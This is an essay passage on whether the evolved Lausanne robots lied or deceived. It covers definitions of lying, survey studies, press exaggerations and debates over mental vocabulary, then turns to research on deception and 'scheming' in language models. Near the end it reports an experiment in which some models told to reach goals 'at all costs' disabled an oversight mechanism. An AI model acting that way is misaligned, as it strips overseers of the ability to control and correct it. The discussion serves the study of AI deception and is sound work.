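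Adding more altered robots wouldn't supply what is missing, and could eventually destroy the code. Suppose that following a true light gains a clone 100 points and following a false one loses it 60. Following lights is then worthwhile as long as more than 60/160, or 37.5%, of them are true, so the code could survive even if most lights were false. Vervet monkey calls may be similar. Shea and colleagues point out that a call can mean "snake" even if many of the calls are false alarms. If fewer than 37.5% of the lights were true, selection would favour clones that ignored them, and the lights would no longer mean anything.

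### Sobel's definition

The altered robot might count as a liar on a definition that leaves out the speaker's intentions. The economist Joel Sobel gives one in *Lying and Deception in Games* (2019). In his model, a sender observes the state of the world, θ, and sends a message. Some messages have an accepted meaning of the form "the state is in the set Θ₀". Such a message is true if θ is in Θ₀ and a lie if it is not. It is the whole truth if Θ₀ contains only θ. A message without an accepted meaning is neither true nor a lie.

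Suppose a robot can be at the food, at the poison or on the open floor, and the accepted meaning of blue light is "I am at the food". The altered robot then lies whenever it turns on its blue light at the poison or on the open floor. If the accepted meaning were "I am at the food or the poison", its signal at the poison would be true, though not the whole truth. The lights of the unrelated robots of 2007 had no accepted meaning, so their signals were neither true nor lies.

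Read literally, this definition allows a liar without a mind. It would also cover a car park sign that counts the cars correctly but lights up "FULL" when there are spaces because of a wiring fault. Most of us would say the sign is wrong, not lying.

Sobel probably did not intend this result. The paper is about goal-oriented actors, and its informal definition of a lie is a statement that the speaker believes is false. The formal definition omits belief because the sender in the model always knows the state, and so believes that any false message it sends is false. The altered robot has no beliefs, so it lies only according to the formal definition.

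Sobel's definition also depends on a language that exists before the game begins. In games where messages are free and not binding, we can swap the messages, adjust the receiver's responses to match, and get another equilibrium with the same results. A sender that was honest before the swap may be lying after it, because the accepted meanings haven't changed. The robots have no language from outside their colony, so a colony that signals at the poison is not lying just because other colonies use blue light for food.

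On Sobel's account, deceiving is in one way more demanding than lying, because only deceiving requires a "theory of mind". A sender deceives if, according to its own model of the receiver, another message would have brought the receiver's beliefs closer to the truth. A seller who exaggerates lies but deceives no one if every buyer discounts the claims. Many biologists, by contrast, call a firefly deceptive without asking whether it has such a model. So whether "lie" is a stronger word than "deceive" depends on which definitions we compare.

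To support the definition, Sobel cites an experiment by Coleman and Kay, who asked people to judge eight stories. The stories varied in whether a statement was false, whether the speaker believed it was false, and whether the speaker intended to deceive. The four stories people most often called lies were the four in which the speaker believed the statement was false. This supports leaving intention out of the definition, but it counts against applying the formal version to robots, because people's judgments depended most on a belief that the robots lack.

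### What people call a lie

Kneer (2021), in *Can a Robot Lie?*, tested whether people apply the word "lie" to robots as they do to humans. Kneer recruited 399 people in the United States online and analysed the answers of 333, after excluding those who failed attention or comprehension checks, answered too quickly or were not native English speakers.

Each participant read one version of a story about Ken, a hotel receptionist. Ken is either an experienced employee or an advanced AI-driven robot that can make its own decisions. A guest asks to see the manager. Ken thinks she is in her office and doesn't want to be disturbed, but tells the guest she is not in the hotel. In some versions she is in her office, so the reply is false. In others she has gone out without Ken knowing, so the reply is true.

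The table gives the percentage of participants who answered yes to each question. The last two rows are calculated from Kneer's regression results.

| Question | Human, false reply | Robot, false reply | Human, true reply | Robot, true reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Did Ken lie? | 92 | 92 | 75 | 64 |
| Did Ken intend to deceive the guest? | 83 | 85 | 97 | 78 |
| Did Ken actually deceive the guest? | 98 | 97 | 16 | 18 |

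Like Sartre's prisoner, Ken could lie without deceiving anyone. When the reply was false, participants judged the robot and the human almost identically. When it was true, they were significantly less likely to say that the robot had intended to deceive than that the human had. Fewer also called the robot a liar, but this difference was not statistically significant. In both versions, they blamed the robot about as much as the human.

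A later study found less agreement, though it asked about deception instead of lying. Rosero, Dula and colleagues (2024), in *Human perceptions of social robot deception behaviors*, gave each of 498 people one of three stories. In one, a care robot tells a woman with Alzheimer's disease that her husband will be home soon, although it knows he died three years ago. Of the 169 people who read this story, 93 called the robot's behaviour deceptive, 38 did not, and 38 were unsure.

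That is 55%, far below the 97% who said that Ken the robot had deceived the guest with a false reply. The care robot's kind motive may explain part of the gap, since people on average approved of what it did. Some of the rest may be due to the option of answering "not sure", which Kneer did not offer. In another story, a cleaning robot secretly films a guest in a rented house without saying anything false. A larger share of readers, 117 of 161 (73%), called this deceptive, so they did not need a false statement to judge that a robot had deceived someone. But 111 of the 161 readers named the owner or manager of the house as a deceiver, whereas only 36 readers of the Alzheimer's story named a programmer or developer. Rosero and colleagues did not ask whether any of the robots had lied.

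Kneer's results are good evidence that the everyday concept of lying is not limited to humans, since 92% of participants applied the word "lie" to a robot. They may also have meant it literally. In earlier research that Kneer describes, participants could say that an artificial agent had knowledge or that it had "knowledge" in scare quotes, and most chose the word without scare quotes. But people's willingness to describe machines in human terms depends on the context. In another study, people accepted that a machine's painting was art but not that the machine had wanted to make a painting.

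The results can't show whether a robot without beliefs can lie, because the story supplies the beliefs. Ken "knows" the manager's habits, "thinks" she is in her office and answers a question in English. Participants only had to decide whether an agent that says what it thinks is false has lied, and whether being a robot makes a difference.

Kneer argues that how we treat robots depends on popular ideas about their minds, not on demanding philosophical theories. That is a good reason to study how people judge a robot receptionist, but their judgments don't show what is going on inside it. Researchers could describe the Lausanne robots to people without using words like "knows" or "thinks", and ask whether the robots lied. Even if everyone said yes, we would only learn how people use the word "lie", since their answers would add nothing to what we know about the robots' 30 weights.

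## The dispute over calling robots liars

Most readers probably learned of the Lausanne robots from headlines, which used stronger words than the researchers did. In 2007, Floreano and colleagues wrote of "deceptive" strategies and signalling but did not call the robots liars. Early coverage stayed fairly close to this. On 24 February 2007, Zimmer wrote of "cruel deception" in his opening line, but added that the cooperating robots had no code of honour in their heads and merely shared the same instructions. Two weeks later, MIT Technology Review used "deceive" in its headline and "trick" below it.

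### How "deceptive" became "lie"

The headline of Abrams's Discover article of 14 January 2008 used the word "lie". The article itself used "deceive" and "cheater", and reported that one of four types of colony "sometimes" evolved cheaters. Gizmodo's *Scientists Invent Robots That Lie, Real Bender Closer Than Ever* omitted "sometimes" and described four colonies instead of four types. According to Gizmodo, one colony contained "lying cheats" that calmly drove to the food while other robots went to their "battery-death". By 19 January, a user called garlicnation had posted Gizmodo's sentences on the technology forum Slashdot under the title *Robots Learn To Lie*. Gizmodo credited Discover and the Slashdot post credited Gizmodo, so each drew on the previous version rather than the paper.

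Abrams also described "veritable heroes" that signalled danger and died to save others. These were presumably clones with the poison code, which lost points on the black paper but did not die. Floreano, whom Abrams quoted, compared these robots to an animal that cries out when it sees a predator and gets eaten while the others escape, so the comparison with animals came partly from the researchers. But the "heroes" and "cheaters" had the same small network with different weights.

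In 2009, Mitri and colleagues wrote about concealing and suppressing information, yet the headlines hardly changed. Yong used "deceive" in a headline on 17 August, but the article was mostly about concealment. Two days later, Strickland (2009) described "greedy deception-bots" in *To Win the Evolutionary Race, Robots Learn to Deceive*. The strongest headline was Live Science's *Robots Learn to Lie*, though the text described robots that became "more secretive" near the food.

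EPFL, the engineers' own university, directed readers to some of this coverage. Its *Online article on Technology Review* pointed to a piece titled "Robots 'Evolve' the Ability to Deceive", which hedges "Evolve" with quotation marks but not "Deceive". Its *Online article on Discover* pointed to Strickland's article.

The researchers' more careful wording evidently did little to tone down the headlines, but the reporters of 2009 also had earlier coverage to draw on. Strickland's article linked to the 2008 Discover piece. On Slashdot, pdragon04's post *Neural Networks-Equipped Robots Evolve the Ability To Deceive* correctly explained that the robots concealed their signals, and one reader objected that this was not deception. Another comment, which users rated "informative", then repeated the 2008 story about robots that lured others to the poison and watched them die.

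*Robots Reveal Insights into Evolution* (Zyga, 2009) reported the study without using "lie" or "deceive", and quoted Mitri as saying, "We do not claim that our robots are the same as any animals". Mitri presented the robots as a source of hypotheses that biologists could test on real animals. Such a model has to resemble animals in how selection acts on their signals, but it need not resemble them in what goes on inside them.

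### What the press got wrong

Several press claims were mistaken or doubtful regardless of whether "lie" is a suitable word.

| Claim | Where it appeared | What the experiments found |
|---|---|---|
| Cheaters lit up at the poison to pass it off as food | Abrams, Gizmodo | In 2007, lights tended to be far from the food, with no special mention of the poison. In 2009, robots shone less at the food than at the poison. |
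| The behaviour took 50 generations | Abrams, Gizmodo | The 2007 results describe robots after 500 generations. |
| The robots "learned" | Abrams, Popular Science, Strickland, Live Science | Each robot's weights stayed fixed for life, and selection changed the population. |
| Related robots tricked outsiders | MIT Technology Review | The researchers introduced no outsiders. The misleading lights came from groups in which all the robots were unrelated. |
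| The researchers designed the robots to cooperate | Popular Science | The computer bred from the best single robots and gave no points for helping. |
| The 1,000 robots formed ten groups | Popular Science | They formed 100 groups of ten. |

An anecdote about competing robots that signalled at the poison gives some support to the claim about poison. The word "learned" is also defensible in one sense. As a Slashdot reader pointed out in 2009, engineers use "learning" for any automatic method of adjusting a neural network, including artificial evolution. But a newspaper reader is more likely to imagine a robot discovering that honesty puts it at a disadvantage.

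To help relatives and trick strangers, as the story about outsiders has it, a robot would have to tell them apart. The robots could not, because a clone's blue light and a stranger's look the same to the camera. Mitri notes that the robots could not direct their behaviour at particular individuals.

The robots were competitors from the first generation. The claim that the researchers designed them to cooperate makes "lie" seem more apt than it is, because a robot made to help others would be failing to do its part if it stayed dark at the food. Avoiding blue light did not raise a robot's score, so there is no sign that it was a defence against deceivers. Popular Science also wrote, however, that a third of the robots evolved to "look for the liars" by avoiding the light, and Strickland attributed this to a "principle" that a flashing robot must be far from food.

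### The case against mental words

In his 1976 paper *Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity*, the AI researcher Drew McDermott criticised how his colleagues named parts of their programs. A programmer would call a procedure "UNDERSTAND" or a data structure "GOAL", and then feel that the program understood something or had a goal. In choosing the name, the programmer had assumed what the program was supposed to demonstrate. McDermott suggested using a meaningless label instead, such as "G0034", and seeing whether anyone was still convinced.

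If we call the robots' food input G1 and their light output G2, we can say that a negative weight from G1 to G2 spread through the population because robots with that weight kept their places on the grey paper longer. Nothing in this description suggests a lie. In 2008, one Slashdot reader complained about the label "poison" as well as "lying", with some justification. "Poison" makes the luring sound murderous, when a robot drawn onto the black paper loses only a few points.

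Simple machines can look purposeful even without suggestive names. Mitri cites the neuroscientist Valentino Braitenberg, whose book *Vehicles* (1984) describes imaginary carts with two light sensors and two motors. If each sensor drives the motor on its own side, the cart turns away from a lamp. If the wires cross, it speeds into the lamp. Braitenberg playfully called the first cart a coward and the second aggressive, although they differ only in how the sensors are wired to the motors.

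In 1894 the psychologist C. Lloyd Morgan warned against explaining an animal's behaviour by a higher mental faculty when a lower one would do, a rule now known as Morgan's canon. His terrier could open a garden gate by lifting the latch with its head. Morgan had seen the dog hit on the trick by accident and gradually get better at it, but a visitor who hadn't might have concluded that it understood latches. A weighted sum explains when the robots' light goes on, so by Morgan's rule we shouldn't also attribute to them a wish to mislead.

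Calling someone a liar also blames them, because it implies that they knew the truth and chose to say something else. A robot with fixed weights had no such choice.

Defenders of mental words can reply that McDermott's test removes too much. The description with G1 and G2 doesn't explain why the weight spread unless we add that light at the food attracts competitors, and "competitor" is not a term from electronics. They can also point out that Morgan's canon is a rule about evidence, not a proof that higher faculties are absent. Morgan allowed appeals to higher faculties when there was independent evidence that the animal had them. The canon doesn't apply to "deception" in the biologists' sense, which doesn't attribute any faculty to the signaller.

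"Lie" is harder to defend in this way, though everyday English has a looser use of the word. In the 2008 Slashdot thread, someone answered the critics with a dictionary entry that included anything "serving to convey a false impression", such as a flashy car. Readers would not take "lying cheats" in this sense, though a headline writer could claim to have meant it that way.

### The case for "deception"

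Biologists give many everyday social words fixed technical meanings. The glossary of Mitri's thesis defines altruism as behaviour that reduces the actor's lifetime survival and reproduction and increases the recipient's. It defines a deceptive signal as one that harms receivers and evolved because it harms them. Neither definition includes a motive, so a biologist can call a bacterium altruistic or a firefly deceptive without judging its character.

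The glossary also has a milder term, "unreliable", for a signal that evolved because it leaves receivers worse off than a cue would. Mitri's examples include bluffing and camouflage. "Unreliable" would have been more accurate than "deceptive" for the robots that hid the food, because selection made their lights less useful to others than random flashing had been.

Technical words can also lead to predictions. In 1978, the biologists Richard Dawkins and John Krebs argued that if deceivers leave more offspring than honest signallers, they should spread, so deception should be more common in nature than people had thought. The false alarms of great tits and capuchins fit this prediction. For the robots, "deceptive" implied that selection favoured lights that drew competitors away from the food. The 2009 data on light frequencies did not support this, and the researchers changed their wording.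 A description is scientifically useful if evidence can count against it in this way. "Liar" seems to add no further prediction for these robots, except perhaps that they would try something else when others stopped believing them, which they can't do.

The primatologist Frans de Waal warned against "anthropodenial", his term for the opposite error to anthropomorphism, which is refusing to see humanlike traits in animals or animal-like traits in ourselves. He argued that when a chimpanzee and a person behave alike in similar circumstances, we should start by assuming that similar mental processes are responsible. The two species share a recent ancestor, so the alternative is that evolution produced the same behaviour twice by different means.

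Robots and people have no common ancestor, so this argument doesn't apply to robots. Selection produced the robots' lights and the capuchins' false alarms separately, much as it produced the wings of insects and birds. We can compare those wings as devices for flying without expecting them to have the same structure. De Waal's warning therefore supports comparing how the robots' lights and the monkeys' calls affect receivers, but it gives us no reason to think that anything in a robot resembles what a monkey wants or knows.

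The press coverage gives critics of the technical use a stronger argument. Headline readers don't see the technical definition, and within a year of the 2007 paper "deceptive" had become "lie". Floreano and colleagues had used the word without defining it, and the definition in Mitri's thesis came two years later. Defenders can answer that using "conceal" and "suppress" worked no better in 2009, so avoiding "deceptive" might not have helped. On balance, the technical term is worth keeping for signals that meet its definition, provided that researchers state the definition where they use it. "Liar" has no comparable use, and reporters would lose little by writing that the robots hid the food.

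### Do only the programmers deceive?

Another objection is that machines never deceive anyone, because the real deceivers are the people who program them. Live Science ended its article with an example that fits this objection well. In the film *2010*, a scientist learns that the computer HAL broke down because officials had ordered it to hide a space mission's purpose from the crew.

On the traditional definition, deception requires an intent to cause a false belief. Neither the robots in the Lausanne experiment nor the researchers who programmed them deceived anyone in this sense, even though the robots' lights misled other robots. The researchers did not program the robots to hide the food and did not intend to give anyone a false belief, and the robots had no beliefs that could be false.

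Even if the researchers knew what they were doing, creating the conditions for an act isn't the same as performing it. They made the food patch too small for the group and bred from individual winners, and by 2009 they expected selection to favour robots that concealed the food. In the same way, a teacher who seats students close together and gives a prize for the best mark doesn't copy anything, even if she expects some of them to.

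The teacher may still share responsibility for the copying, which shows that we can hold people responsible without finding a deceiver. Suppose a warehouse company breeds control programs for its delivery robots and scores each robot by the parcels it delivers. The robots evolve to signal "aisle blocked" when an aisle is free, which keeps it clear for them. A worker who believes the signal takes another route and gets hurt. No robot or engineer meant to mislead her, but the company was still careless. It chose the scoring rule, and it could have checked whether the signals were true or scored the robots as a team. The Lausanne results had already shown that competition between individuals can make signals unreliable.

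The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that learning machines can create a "responsibility gap", because it seems unfair to blame makers for behaviour they could not predict. The worry is serious when nobody could have foreseen the harm or tested for it. It is less convincing in the warehouse, where the engineers could not have predicted which false signal would evolve but could have tested for false signals in general. Calling the robots liars would direct blame at them, although they are the only party that can't answer for what happened. People may be inclined to blame them anyway, since Kneer's participants blamed the robot receptionist about as much as the human one.

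### The same choice in research on current AI

Researchers who study language models also have to decide whether "deception" requires intent. Several, including Park, Goldstein and colleagues, have adopted definitions that don't require it. In *Alignment of Language Agents* (2021), Zachary Kenton and colleagues adapted Searcy and Nowicki's definition from animal signalling and explicitly allowed for a signaller that withholds a signal. The survey *AI Deception: Risks, Dynamics, and Controls* (November 2025) cites Kenton and colleagues and work on animals. It counts a system's behaviour as deception if the behaviour causes false beliefs and leads to outcomes that suit the system's objectives, whatever the system's mental states.

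These definitions let researchers avoid asking whether a machine has a mind, but they are less precise than the biological one. An animal or a Lausanne robot benefits by leaving more copies of its genome. A chatbot already in use may gain nothing comparable when a user believes a false answer. To say that it benefits, we have to refer either to the rewards it received in training or to a goal it has now, and the definition was meant to avoid relying on things like goals.

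*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) takes the opposite position, that an agent without beliefs can't really mislead. It argues that the difference between strategic deception and a reflexive response depends on what the deceiver believes. This matters for safety because a developer can look for the prompts that trigger a fixed false answer, whereas a system trying to create a false impression might find another way to do so. On this view, the robots' lights would be reflexive at most. But the paper attributes beliefs by how a system functions, and doesn't require a belief to be an explicit sentence inside the machine.

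Ward and colleagues take a middle position with their behavioural test of belief. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) explains that the test replaces belief as a mental state with a pattern of behaviour called "acceptance". Researchers can then keep a version of "intentional deception" without claiming to know about a machine's inner life, though critics may feel that the word "belief" still suggests more than the test shows.

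### Apes and AI "scheming"

Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons from a Chimp*, questioned claims that AI systems "scheme", or covertly and strategically pursue goals their developers don't want. They compared research on scheming with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language. The chimpanzee Washoe learned 132 signs and signed "water bird" on seeing a swan. Observers took this as a new combination of words, but they could not tell how often such combinations would occur by chance.

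The psychologist Herb Terrace had hoped to show that a chimpanzee called Nim could use language. He recorded all of Nim's exchanges with his trainers, and the recordings showed that the trainers had been prompting the right signs without realising it. Nim's longest "sentence" was a string of 16 signs repeatedly demanding an orange.

Summerfield and colleagues see similar weaknesses in studies of scheming, including reliance on anecdotes, poor controls and unwarranted mentalistic language. In one experiment they describe, researchers told models to achieve their goal "at all costs" and then let them discover that their developers wanted something else. Some models disabled an oversight mechanism. The instruction may have worked rather like the trainers' prompts, so researchers would need to run the experiment without it before attributing the goal to the models. Summerfield and colleagues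 want better evidence because they take the risk of scheming seriously.

More recently, Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, keep human terms such as "deception" but argue that claims about what a system does, what effects this has and which internal mechanism causes it each need their own kind of evidence. For example, counting flashes shows that the robots stay dark at the food. Comparing populations with random and evolved lights shows that staying dark gives other robots less information. To identify the mechanism, one could change the weight from the food input to the light and see whether the robot lights up.

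Gupta and colleagues also show that some measurements of misbehaviour in language models are fragile. When they rescored the same set of model answers with different AI judges and cut-off rules, the share that counted as misaligned ranged from 3.7% to 12.9%. After they trained a model on unpopular but harmless aesthetic preferences, 5.88% of its coherent answers counted as misaligned. They also found that 18% of the scenarios in a deception benchmark lacked the facts needed to judge whether an answer was true. Some of the reported misbehaviour may therefore come from the way researchers measure it, though these results don't show that language models are honest.

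*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) recommends more cautious language. It argues that good performance alone is not adequate evidence of a mind, humanlike or not. The review allows that a machine could have a very different kind of mind, but notes that we would then need a way to detect it, since comparisons with familiar behaviour might mislead us.

### Why the robots are not evidence about language models

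The Lausanne experiments can't settle this dispute, because language models differ from the robots in almost every relevant way. A language model has billions of weights, compared with about 30 in each robot, and can use everything earlier in a conversation. Its sentences also already have meanings, unlike the unrelated robots' lights.

The causes of false signals differ too. Selection in the robots acted on how long each one stayed at the food. A language model first learns to predict human writing, which contains many lies and descriptions of lies, and developers then train it further with rewards. Gupta and colleagues explain that behaviour that looks deceptive may come from ambiguous instructions, role-playing, a habit, rewarded in training, of finishing the task, or a real internal goal. The robot experiments do not show which explanation is right in a given case.

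We can't infer that language models have no beliefs from the fact that the robots had none. We can follow everything a robot's controller computes, but nobody can do this for a language model by reading its weights. Researchers have to test its internal states in other ways, such as training a probe, a small classifier, to recognise deception from the model's internal activity. But the probe may react to villains, high stakes or role-play in an honest text. To find out whether an internal state causes a model to mislead, researchers need to alter that state and see whether the false answers change.
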